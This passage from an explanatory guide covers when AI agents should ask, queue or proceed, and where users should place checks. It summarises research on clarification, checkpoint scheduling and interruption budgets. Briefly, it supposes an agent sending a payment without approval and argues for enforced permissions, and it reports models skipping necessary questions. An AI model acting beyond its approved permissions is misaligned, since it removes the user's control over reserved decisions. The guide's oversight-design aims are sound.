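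Every HiL-Bench task has something missing, so a high score doesn't show that an agent leaves the user alone when nothing is missing. *Ambig-DS*, a set of data-science tasks, includes both unclear and fully specified tasks. *Ambig-DS* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, under a policy that discouraged questions, asked on 94% of the tasks with an unclear prediction target and on none of the fully specified ones, which is nearly ideal. But telling an agent to ask less can also suppress necessary questions. Under the same policy, GPT-5.4 asked on none of the tasks that left the measure of success unclear, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on only 5%.

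Models also differ in how readily they act. In *DelegationBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 66% of its decisions and asked in 22%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash acted in 48% and asked in 39%. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choice in all five runs on 88% of the cases, so its tendency to act is mostly stable. A company that replaces the model behind its agent may therefore change how often the agent interrupts people, even if all other settings stay the same. More thinking time doesn't reliably help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally asked for less clarification at higher reasoning effort.

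### Working with a poor estimate

In the printer example, overconfidence wastes much more time than excessive doubt. If the true chance of a mistake is 20% but the agent puts it at 2%, it proceeds and loses an average of 12.5 minutes, 7.5 more than if it had queued. If the true chance is 2% but the agent puts it at 20%, it queues and loses an average of 2.3 minutes, 0.6 more than if it had proceeded.

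A designer who doesn't trust *p* can queue every question of this kind. With two possible answers and these times, queueing loses at most 1.5 minutes per question compared with the best choice. It works only while the agent has other work to do, and the half-minutes add up if the agent has fifty questions a day.

Queueing also provides data for improving the agent's estimates of *p*. The agent can record its guess and *p* before the manager answers, and her answer shows whether the guess was right. After a few weeks, the designer can group the records by type of decision and compare the agent's estimates with how often it was wrong. If the agent proceeds instead, this data is available only when the manager happens to check the work.

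Before letting the agent proceed, the designer needs about 90 of these records for the same type of guess, with no mistakes, to be 95% confident that the agent is wrong less than 3.3% of the time. One manager won't answer 90 questions about duplicate invoices in a month, so the designer will probably have to pool records from many users, even though their companies may treat duplicates differently.

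### Decisions that belong to the user

One objection to the whole approach is that some decisions belong to the user whatever the expected loss. Suppose the company is short of cash and has to pay either the printer or the caterer late. The agent has learned the manager's habits and can predict her choice with 99% accuracy, so *p* is 1%. The expected loss is 1.1 minutes for proceeding and 2.15 for queueing, so under this approach the agent should choose for her. But she has to face the supplier and explain the delay to her board, and she may reasonably mind that an agent made the choice, even if it chose as she would have.

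The calculation can represent part of this. Her complaint applies even when the guess is right, so it belongs in the fixed number of minutes counted against proceeding. Adding 1.5 minutes there makes queueing at least as good as proceeding at every value of *p*. Increasing only the minutes counted for a mistake doesn't have the same effect. Even if a mistake counted as 6,000 minutes, an agent would still proceed if it put its chance of error below 0.025%, which an overconfident agent could easily do.

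Still, it seems strange to measure her authority in minutes, and on a day when queueing would waste a lot of time, the calculation might let the agent make a decision that should be hers. A better approach is to have fixed rules that override the calculation. The manager or her company lists the decisions that the agent may never make alone, such as sending money, writing to a supplier in her name or choosing whom to pay late. For these, the agent can only ask or queue, and the calculation determines which. Ferreira (2026) makes a similar separation in the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, where a person gives the agent a revocable mandate and the agent judges whether to act, ask, wait or hold back only within that mandate.

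The system should enforce the rules rather than rely on the agent to follow them, because an agent could estimate *p* perfectly and still send the payment without approval. It is safer to withhold the bank permission until the manager approves, so the agent can prepare the payment but cannot send it.

A drawback of fixed rules is that every decision on the list becomes a request, even the obvious ones. If the manager has to approve each £4 parking receipt, she may start approving everything by habit, as users of Claude Code did. She could instead let the agent pay known suppliers up to £50 and still decide herself whom to pay late.

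## Placing questions and checks within a long task

Early answers prevent more wasted work, but an agent can ask better-informed questions later in the task. If the finance manager's agent asks in its first minute which account codes to use, her answer keeps it from coding any invoice wrongly. If she answers after 200 invoices, the agent may have 200 entries to redo. But an agent that has opened only three invoices can't ask about the printer's two bills, because it hasn't seen them.

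Trinh and colleagues measured how much an agent learns by exploring its environment before asking questions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in their database tasks when it could access the databases, but 11% when it had only the task descriptions. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the instructions themselves.

Agents that can explore also struggle with problems that surface only during the work. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), agents with improved supporting software were scored on a measure of self-awareness. On these late problems, they scored 44% in command-line tasks and 24% in retail tasks, compared with at least 65% on problems they could discover earlier. The command-line tasks included only nine late problems, so the exact gap is uncertain.

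### How the value of an answer falls

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what an answer is worth at different stages. They used 84 deliberately incomplete tasks from *LHAW* (2026), which distinguishes four kinds of missing information:

- **Goal:** what the user wants produced, such as a spreadsheet file rather than a web page
- **Input:** where the data is
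- **Constraint:** a rule or threshold, such as "all figures in thousands"
- **Context:** background knowledge about the field or the company.

The researchers supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that a fully informed agent would need. The agents couldn't ask for it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs.

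| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
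| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but by 70% learning it no longer helped. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file. Agents that learned this early produced one directly. When they learned it halfway through, two of three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all of them had already finished in the wrong format.

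The paper's abstract claims that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The results on the code repair tasks contradict this, because information about goals, inputs and constraints still raised success by at least 12 points when it arrived 90% of the way through the task. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little. Information about context had even fewer cases and showed no clear pattern. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, agents rarely succeeded even with full information, so timing could make little difference.

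Late answers also waste work. In the simulated company, some of the actions an agent took before getting its answer were ones a fully informed agent would not have taken. Their share rose from zero when the answer came at the 10% mark to 22% when it came at the 90% mark. This is an upper limit on the waste, since some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful.

Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to the amount of work that already depends on the missing information. They argue that if *C* is the share of actions so far that depend on it, the answer is worth at most 1 − *C* of its original value, because the agent can't undo those actions. This limit is too strict for much office work. When an agent enters invoices, every entry depends on the account codes, so *C* is 100% after one invoice, but recoding that invoice takes seconds. A more useful estimate for designers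 is how long the agent would need to redo everything that depends on the answer.

The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which models could choose whether and when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are from 2025, but designers should still test whether a newer agent asks about goals early enough.

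### A model of when the user should check

An agent that has confidently misread an invoice won't ask about it, so the user also needs to check the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates where to put these checks.

Researchers first watched eight people use three commercial agents for five tasks, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Seven disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. Being able to take control at any time didn't solve this, because six said they still didn't know when to look.

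Most people handled mistakes in the same four stages:

1. **Confirmation:** The user compares the result with what she wanted.
2. **Diagnosis:** If something is wrong, she goes through the steps from the beginning until she finds the first mistake.
3. **Correction:** She tells the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redoing:** The agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

People diagnosed the agent's mistake in 35 of the 40 trials and had the agent correct it in 33. In two more, they fixed the spreadsheet themselves instead of making the agent repeat the work. In the remaining five, they failed to identify the mistake, sometimes because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

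The model adds up the time these stages take. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. If every step has the same error rate *e* and takes the same time, the expected time from there to the end is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + (1 − *e*)^(*j* − *i*) × *V*(*j*) + the sum, over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of

(1 − *e*)^(*m* − *i* − 1) × *e* × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

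where

- *c* is the time for one confirmation
- *d* is the time to inspect one step during diagnosis
- *f* is the time to explain the correction
- *r* is the time to redo one step
- *V*(*x*) is the lowest expected time still needed once step *x* is confirmed.

The first line covers the confirmation and the case where every step was right. The sum covers each possible position of the first mistake. If the first mistake is at step *m*, the user inspects every step up to *m*, the agent redoes everything from *m* to *j*, and the steps before *m* count as confirmed.

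A program finds the best places for checks by working backwards from the last step, which always has one. For each possible starting point, it tries every possible next check and keeps the one that gives the shortest total time. The correction time *f* doesn't affect the placement, because the user has to correct every mistake under any schedule.

Error rates and times can also differ between steps. In one 16-step simulation by Zhou and colleagues, steps six to nine had a 25% error rate and the others had 5% or 10%. The best schedule put more checks around the riskier steps.

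The model makes four main assumptions:

- An output is clearly either right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well, so she has to review the steps in order.
- A mistake spoils the steps after it unless someone corrects it.
- Once she has confirmed a step, all earlier steps are right.

The third assumption fits a wrong rule for handling part-payments, which affects every later invoice, but not a single mistyped amount, which the agent can correct without changing anything else. An extra check saves much less time on that sort of mistake. The fourth assumption also means that the user never misses a mistake, but people missed mistakes in five of the 40 trials.

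### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checks with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played Overcooked, in 8 to 16 steps. Everyone tried both schedules in all three tasks.

With intermediate checks, participants took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.54% less. They spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work. They spent more time on confirmation in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

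Intermediate checks helped mostly when the mistake was early, reducing the time by about 29%. They reduced it by about 2% when the mistake was in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when it was late.

The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every trial in the comparison contained a mistake, but the error rates the researchers used in their model imply a mistake in only about two-thirds of runs. In the other third, extra checks would only have added time. The participants also had no other work for a check to interrupt, which may be why 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow.

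### A task with 30 steps

Suppose an agent has to complete 30 steps and gets each one wrong 3% of the time. The chance that it makes no mistake is 0.97^30, or 40%, so there is a 60% chance of at least one. Zhou and colleagues used 10 seconds for a confirmation, 3 seconds to inspect a step and 10 seconds to redo one in their simulated image-editing task. The same times give the following results, in seconds, without the initial run and the corrections, which take equally long under every schedule:

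| Checks | Confirmation | Diagnosis | Redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 309 | 3 | 9 | 321 |
| After every ten steps | 39 | 14 | 51 | 104 |
| Only at the end | 19 | 33 | 144 | 196 |

The agent fails at each step an average of 0.03 / 0.97 = 0.031 times before getting it right. With a single check at the end, a mistake at step 1 means redoing 30 steps, a mistake at step 2 means redoing 29, and so on. The expected time spent redoing steps is 10 × 0.031 × (30 + 29 + … + 1), or about 144 seconds. With checks every ten steps, the agent never has to redo more than ten steps at a time, which reduces the expected time to 51 seconds.

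If the agent checked in after every step, each check would probably take less than 10 seconds, but it would have to take only 3 seconds for this schedule to match checking every ten steps. The best evenly spaced schedule has four checks and takes 100 seconds, so the exact number of checks hardly matters.

The result changes for someone who is busy with other work. Add three minutes to each check for the interruption, the middle estimate for the finance manager, and count each minute of redoing as a fifth of a minute of her time, as in the printer example. The totals, in minutes, are:

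| | After every step | After every ten steps | Only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the agent, 10-second steps | 5.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Busy elsewhere, 10-second steps | 98 | 12.8 | 7.1 |
| Busy elsewhere, 5-minute steps | 99 | 17.8 | 21.0 |

When the steps are short, the manager should check only at the end, since the agent can redo all 30 in five minutes. When each step takes five minutes, checking partway through is worth the interruption. Checking halfway and at the end is slightly better than checking every ten steps, at 17 minutes.

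If mistakes are rare, the model leads to a simple approximation for the best number of steps between checks:

√(2*c* / (*e* × (*r* + *d*)))

For someone watching the agent, this is √(20 / (0.03 × 13)), or about 7. For the busy manager with five-minute steps, *c* is 190 seconds and *r* is 60, which gives about 14. Because of the square root, a rough estimate is good enough. If the designer's estimate of the error rate is twice the true rate, the checks are only about 30% too close together.

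### Whether errors are equally likely throughout

The example gives every step the same error rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) similarly proposed a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. He called the evidence only suggestive, and by 2026 he had concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data on how often agents complete tasks of different lengths can't be used to determine how the failure rate changes during a task. If some tasks are harder than others, the overall failure rate can appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task give some evidence that the rate rises for several models, but only under assumptions that the data can't confirm.

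Failed runs suggest that mistakes often start early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs and found that the original fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. If the error rate were a constant 3% per step over 30 steps, the median first mistake would come at step 12, or 40% of the way through. But the method looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure, and an agent with a higher error rate would also make its first mistake earlier. The runs were also annotated by a language model.

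Their study also found that in 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated if it had gone back to an earlier state. This is a reason to show the user the plan before the run starts, and to make sure the agent changes the plan after a correction.

### When people step in themselves

Another way to place checks is to learn from where users intervene. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CowCorpus, a collection of 400 web tasks that 20 people carried out with an agent. Each person did ten tasks that were the same for everyone and ten of their own choice, and could pause the agent or take over at any time.

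People stepped in to correct mistakes, to help with awkward web pages, and to enforce preferences they hadn't mentioned. Some asked for toothpaste without naming a brand and realized they cared about the brand only when they saw what the agent was doing. A check partway through the task could reveal such a preference where a question at the start might not.

The researchers sorted the participants into four groups:

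| Group | How often they stepped in | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | Let the agent finish |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Alternated with the agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Made a short correction and handed control back |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | Tended to finish the task themselves |

The four groups cover only 20 people, so they describe the participants rather than established types of user. Still, they suggest that one schedule won't suit everyone.

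The researchers trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. In a test with 251 steps and 37 interventions, the best model predicted 16 interventions, of which eight were right, so it missed 29. It was correct on 85.3% of the steps, the same as a program that always predicts no intervention. The paper reports improvements of between 61.4% and 63.4%, but these are relative to the same models before training, which did much worse than that program. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the commercial models tested, found 43% of the interventions without examples or extra reasoning, but about four in five of the interventions it predicted were false alarms.

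In a follow-up, 16 people used an agent that asked them to step in only when a model predicted they would. Their ratings were 36.8% higher than the earlier agent's. Only four of the 16 had used both agents, and participants may simply have liked being interrupted less.

These predictions are too weak to use for placing a background agent's checks. They also describe people who were watching the agent, and the manager isn't watching while she writes her report.

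### Marking checkpoints before a run

A designer can have the agent mark its questions and checks in the plan before it starts the main work:

1. **Look around first.** The agent reads the instructions and samples the material without changing anything. For the invoices, it might open twenty from different suppliers and the bank statement.
2. **Ask about goals and rules.** It then asks whatever would affect most of the work, such as which account codes to use, and shows the manager the plan. Questions about inputs can wait a little longer, but the agent should raise them in the first half of the task.
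3. **Mark the actions that are hard to undo.** Each one gets a check beforehand. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, a check after a payment or message comes too late for consent.
4. **Space the other checks.** The designer estimates the error rate and the times, counting only mistakes that spread to later work, and applies the approximation above.
5. **Move the checks to sensible places.** A check should come at the end of a unit the manager can judge, such as one month's invoices, and closer to steps where the agent often fails.
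6. **Decide whether the agent waits at each check.** The comparison of asking and queueing from the printer example applies here too. When the request reaches the manager also depends on what she is doing.
7. **Recalculate after a correction.** If the plan changes, the old checkpoints may no longer fit.

At its earlier pace, the finance manager's agent needs eight minutes for ten invoices. Suppose each group of ten has a 3% chance of a mistake that spreads, and a check takes four minutes of the manager's time, including the interruption. If inspecting a group takes half a minute and redoing it counts as 1.6 minutes, the best spacing between checks is √(2 × 4 / (0.03 × (0.5 + 1.6))), or about 11 groups. The agent should therefore request one check around the 120th invoice and another at the end.

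If the error rate falls to a quarter of what it was, the checks can be twice as far apart, which leaves only the final one. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a 16-step task needed checks after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one at the end when it got 99% right. They suggest estimating the error rate from benchmark results first, then updating it as users find mistakes. For example, if the designer starts from 3 errors in 100 steps and users then find one error in 200 checked steps, the new estimate is 4 in 300, or 1.3%, and the checks can be 1.5 times as far apart.

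*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise recommends relaxing approvals based on demonstrated performance. This works for the routine checks in step 4, but the checks before payments stay because the manager has reserved those decisions for herself. The early questions are also still needed, because even an agent that never makes a mistake can't determine which account codes she wants unless someone has told it or written them down.

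## Limiting questions and sharing one person among several agents

Suppose the finance manager now runs four agents at once, one each for matching invoices, booking her travel, comparing insurance quotes and checking expense claims. Each agent weighs its own question against the disruption it would cause, as in the printer example, and at ten past ten all four decide to ask. Each request is reasonable on its own, but each agent estimates its wait as if no other agent were asking. If the manager handles one request each time she pauses in her writing, the last agent waits until her fourth pause.

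### How many agents people run

Most people don't yet have to divide their attention among several agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured the highest number of OpenAI Codex agents each user had running at once during one week in June. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had more than one, and most of the others peaked at two. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% stayed at one, while 28.6% reached five or more.

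Two agents had to overlap for only 30 seconds to count as concurrent, so these peaks exaggerate how many agents people usually supervise. The heaviest users do run several, though. At the 99th percentile, OpenAI employees ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. OpenAI doesn't limit its employees' use, so they aren't typical, though they may show where other companies are heading.

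Wilmers, Catipon, Massenkoff and McCrory studied Anthropic's staff in October 2026, using company records and 17 interviews. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

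Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* describes the 80% as time spent waiting for new instructions. That probably includes agents that had finished their work, so unanswered questions didn't necessarily hold up the agents for that long. But people's attention is clearly scarce. In non-technical departments, reading everything the agents produced would take more than half of the working week. Some employees have built tools to follow their agents without checking every result, according to Exame's *Adeus, código júnior?* (2026).

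### How questions delay one another

If the manager has a 25% chance of answering one question in any ten-minute period, a single question waits 40 minutes on average. If all four agents have stopped to ask a question, their average waits are 40, 80, 120 and 160 minutes, for a total of 400 minutes. Calculating each wait as if no other agent were waiting would give a total of only 160 minutes.

An agent should also search harder for an answer on its own when other agents are waiting for the same person. Finding the answer saves 40 minutes when one agent is waiting, but 160 when four are, because removing one question also shortens the wait for the others, reducing the total from 400 minutes to 240.

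### Searching, asking and working

Wang and colleagues, whose formula for repeated searches appeared in the printer example, build this competition for attention into a model. Each task has one missing fact and some *independent work*, meaning steps that don't need that fact. A central controller makes the decisions for all the agents. Time passes in periods, and each period goes as follows:

1. The controller chooses which new questions to submit. A submitted question stays pending until the person answers it or the agent withdraws it.
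2. The person is either available or busy. If she is available, she answers at most one question, which doesn't have to be the oldest.
3. Each agent searches its records, does independent work or waits. It can do only one of these in a period.
4. If a search finds the missing fact, the agent withdraws its question.

The controller tries to minimize the total penalty for searches, notifications, answers and the delay to each unfinished task. Delaying a more urgent task carries a higher penalty. Withdrawing a question saves the person the time to answer it, but the notification has already distracted them.

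Consider an agent that has only the missing fact left to find. It has asked, but the person is busy. Another search is worthwhile if

*q* × (*h* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

where

- *q* is the chance that the next search succeeds
- *h* is the cost of answering the question
- *w* is the cost of one period's delay
- *a* is the chance that the person is available in a period
- *c* is the cost of a search.

The person takes 1/*a* periods to answer on average, so a successful search saves the amount in brackets. In one of the paper's examples, *h* and *w* are both 1, *a* is 50% and *c* is 0.1, so a success saves 3. There is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The chance of success is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. After four failures it is 4.3%, which makes another search worth 0.13, slightly more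 than *c*. After five failures, another search is worth only 0.07, so the agent should stop.

When to ask depends heavily on how much the notification disrupts the user. In the same example, the agent should ask immediately if the disruption is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8. The agent can therefore add a question silently to the manager's decision queue at once and keep searching, but it should search a little longer before sending a question that makes her phone buzz.

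### Why spare work can justify asking earlier

As in the printer example, an agent with other work to do may do better to ask early. Another example from Wang and colleagues gives an idea of how much this saves. A period's delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time, and there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, which one search will then find. Working through the two strategies gives these expected costs:

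| | Search first, and ask if that fails | Ask first, and search if the person is busy |
|---|---|---|
| No independent work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of independent work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An idle agent loses no working time by searching, but an agent with other work has to postpone that work. Even for the busy agent, asking first saves only 1.4%, and it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A designer who suspects she has underestimated how disruptive interruptions are could reasonably have the agent search first. The pattern extends beyond this example. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of independent work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings the researchers tested.

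The advantage of asking first also depends on the agent being able to keep searching and withdraw the question. If it had to stop searching once it had asked, searching first would have the lower total cost in both rows. Allowing withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting tested, but the person answered more questions in 19% to 40% of them. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging an agent only by how rarely it asks.

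### Why a separate score for each question isn't enough

A simple way to order the manager's queue is to give each question a score for urgency and show the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated from one task alone always gives the best order. Their counterexample, applied to the manager's agents, looks like this:

| Agent | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that its records contain the answer |
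|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 4 | 75% |
| Insurance | 1 | 10% |
| Travel | 0.5 | 0% |

The manager is always available but answers only one question per period. If only the invoice and insurance agents need her, she should answer the invoice question first, for a total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If the travel agent also needs her, she should answer the insurance question first, for a total cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65, because the invoice agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving her free to answer the travel question. The invoice and insurance tasks are the same in both cases, so a score computed for each task separately must put them in the wrong order in one case.

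The wrong order is only 0.6% worse in one case and 4% worse in the other. A designer with three or four agents can therefore rank questions by urgency without losing much, as long as the agents keep searching while they wait.

### The pairwise policy

The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks, so calculating the best plan exactly is practical only for a few agents. The Pairwise Coordination Policy that Wang and colleagues propose uses an estimate instead:

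estimated cost = the cost of each task if it had the person to itself + the extra cost that each pair of tasks would have from sharing her

Both parts are small enough to calculate exactly. In the example with four waiting agents, each would wait 40 minutes if it were the only one, for a total of 160 minutes. Sharing the person adds 40 minutes for each of the six pairs of agents, or 240 minutes. The sum is 400 minutes, which is the correct total. The estimate isn't always exact, but it is when no more than two facts are missing or when every agent has run out of useful searches and independent work.

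In each period, the controller compares plans for which agents ask the person questions, which agents get answers and what each agent does. It adds each plan's immediate penalty to the estimated penalty for the situation that would follow, and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

The researchers tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each:

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
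|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.07% | |
| The same calculation, but ignoring that the tasks share a person | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 31% | 18% |
| Finish the independent work, search once, then ask | 43% | 29% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 31% |

Most of the improvement over the three simple rules comes simply from weighing the drawbacks of searching and asking. Accounting for the other agents adds only about 1% in these small cases. It matters more as the number of agents grows, and in a separate simulation it saved an average of 12% at 48 tasks.

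Accounting for sharing also matters more when the person is rarely available and searching is expensive. In a small test of these conditions, language-model agents chose suppliers while a script played the manager, who was available in a quarter of the periods. A search cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success. Success would save a single agent about 4.5, so the expected saving was only 1.1, less than the cost of the search, and the policy that ignored sharing never searched. The pairwise policy searched 3.6 times per group of four tasks and asked three questions instead of four, which reduced costs by 11% on average. The saving varied widely across the ten groups, but the model predicts a similar saving of 9%.

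### What the model leaves out

Agents in the model never guess, so they can't mark the printer's second invoice as a probable duplicate and carry on. In the model, answers and successful searches are also always correct. In a real company, an agent might find last year's insurance limit, withdraw its question and use the wrong figure. When an agent withdraws a question, it should name the document it relied on so that the manager can spot a mistake.

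In the model, the person answers at most one question per period, and her availability in one period is independent of her availability in the next. Real people tend to clear several questions at once, so the waits in the 400-minute example are probably longer than they would be with most managers. The model also treats each answer as equally burdensome, whether she has just dealt with a related question or an unrelated one.

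The controller needs estimates of how likely searches are to succeed and how often the person is available. When the researchers gave the pairwise policy wrong estimates, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but in the worst case it was 10% above. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, ignoring the other agents gave slightly better results on average.

### Interruption budgets

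A designer without these estimates can limit the number of questions instead. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested an interruption budget, which caps the optional questions an agent may ask in a task. Logins and confirmations that the rules require don't count toward the cap. Once an agent has used up its budget, it has to continue without further answers.

The researchers also measured how demanding the questions were. Their attention cost for a task is the sum, over all optional questions, of

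1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

where *r* is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how worthwhile it is, from 0 to 10. A question is worthwhile if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't get it from the conversation or its tools. A language model gives both scores.

For example, a clear question about whether the printer did one job or two might score 18 and 9, for a penalty of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. A rambling message asking which bank the company uses, when the agent already has the statement, might score 8 and 1, for a penalty of 1 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.5. That is about twice as much, although both count as one question.

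To check the formula, two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. The score for how worthwhile the questions were, used alone, matched their judgments about as often, so unnecessary questions seem to bother people more than badly worded ones. But the annotators were reading transcripts and had no work of their own to interrupt.

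The main experiment used eight models in four domains: retail, airline and telecom support, and online shopping. Without a budget, the agents earned 49.4 out of 100 points for their work on average. The budgets had these effects:

| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Share of total points kept | Share of the points gained by asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
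| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column is the fairer measure because agents that asked nothing still earned about 35 points. A budget of one question loses half the benefit of asking. According to Zhang and colleagues, a budget is worthwhile for users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of attention cost. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%, and a version of the value-of-information approach didn't reduce it at all, though the researchers say they didn't compare against an optimized version.

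The right limit on questions depends on how well the model asks them. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When the researchers valued a unit of attention at three points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. A designer who switches to a model that is better at asking may therefore want to raise the limit.

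### Reviewing each question against memory

A cap doesn't stop an agent from wasting its one question on something the user has already said. Zhang and colleagues added a review step, in which the model checks each proposed question against a memory of the task that contains the user's exact replies, a summary of the agent's findings, and links to the evidence. The model then approves the question, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it.

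With the same budgets, having a model review the agents' questions using the memory reduced attention cost by another 13%. The review removed 20% of the questions scored low for value, but only 5% of those scored high. The agents earned slightly fewer points because they asked less, but they did about as well as unreviewed agents with the same attention cost. Reviewing questions without the memory made the results worse because the model couldn't tell which questions were repeats.

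The review also sometimes blocked necessary questions. In the shopping tasks, it treated the options on a product page as if the shopper had already chosen among them. Requiring a reason backed by evidence for every block raised the score by 5.2 points in a test with three models. The finance manager's agent could make the same mistake if it found two sets of account codes in the company's files and assumed she wanted the newer one.

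Language models played the users in all these tests, and the results depended on how much information they volunteered. With a budget of one question, the review raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 11.7 points when the users revealed only what they were asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the tests' original instructions. The researchers don't know which behavior is more realistic. Simulated users also answer immediately, so the tests don't show what happens when a real user is busy for an hour.

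### A shared budget for four agents

Zhang and colleagues tested one agent at a time. If each of the manager's four agents can ask three questions, she may get twelve in a morning. These would take 48 minutes if each interruption takes three minutes and each answer takes one. A shared limit of six questions would reduce this to 24 minutes, and delivering some questions together would reduce it further.

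The designer has to divide the shared budget, or the agent that starts first may use it all. One option is to set aside a single question for each agent and leave the other two for whichever agent would lose most by guessing. This is untested, but it takes into account that a question from the travel agent leaves the manager with less attention for the invoices. Approvals the manager has reserved for herself shouldn't count towards the limit, because an agent that has run out of questions must still get her approval before sending a payment.

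An agent that has used up its questions can proceed on a guess if a mistake would be easy to correct. Otherwise, it should set the affected items aside and list them as unresolved in its report.

The agents also need a shared record of her answers. If she tells the expenses agent that the Leeds office closed in March, the invoice agent shouldn't have to ask. The record should keep permissions separate from facts, since allowing one agent to pay a £40 taxi fare doesn't allow another to pay the printer.

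After a week, the designer can review the questions that reached the manager and mark those that she had already answered or whose answers were in the company's files. If a third of the questions are marked, fixing the record of her answers and the file search will spare her more trouble than lowering the question budget, which would also block questions that only she can answer.

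## Writing requests and reports for someone who has been away

By lunchtime, the finance manager has spent three hours on her board report and hasn't thought about the printer. She may never have seen the invoice numbers. When she picks up her phone, she will probably answer from whatever is on the screen. Suppose it shows this:

> Potential duplicate: INV-2291 / INV-2296. Apply dedup before reconciliation? Yes / No

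Without the agent's working notes, the manager can't tell which supplier the message concerns, how much money is involved or what the agent will do if she taps "Yes". She can either guess or read back through the task, which may take longer than answering.

### What a request should contain

| Part | What the manager needs to know |
|---|---|
| Decision | What she has to settle, in words she would use herself |
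| Reason | What the agent found that its instructions didn't cover |
| Options | What the agent will do after each answer, and what follows from it |
| Recommendation | Which option the agent would choose, and why |
| Deadline | When the agent needs the answer |
| No answer | What the agent will do if she doesn't reply |

With these parts, the request becomes:

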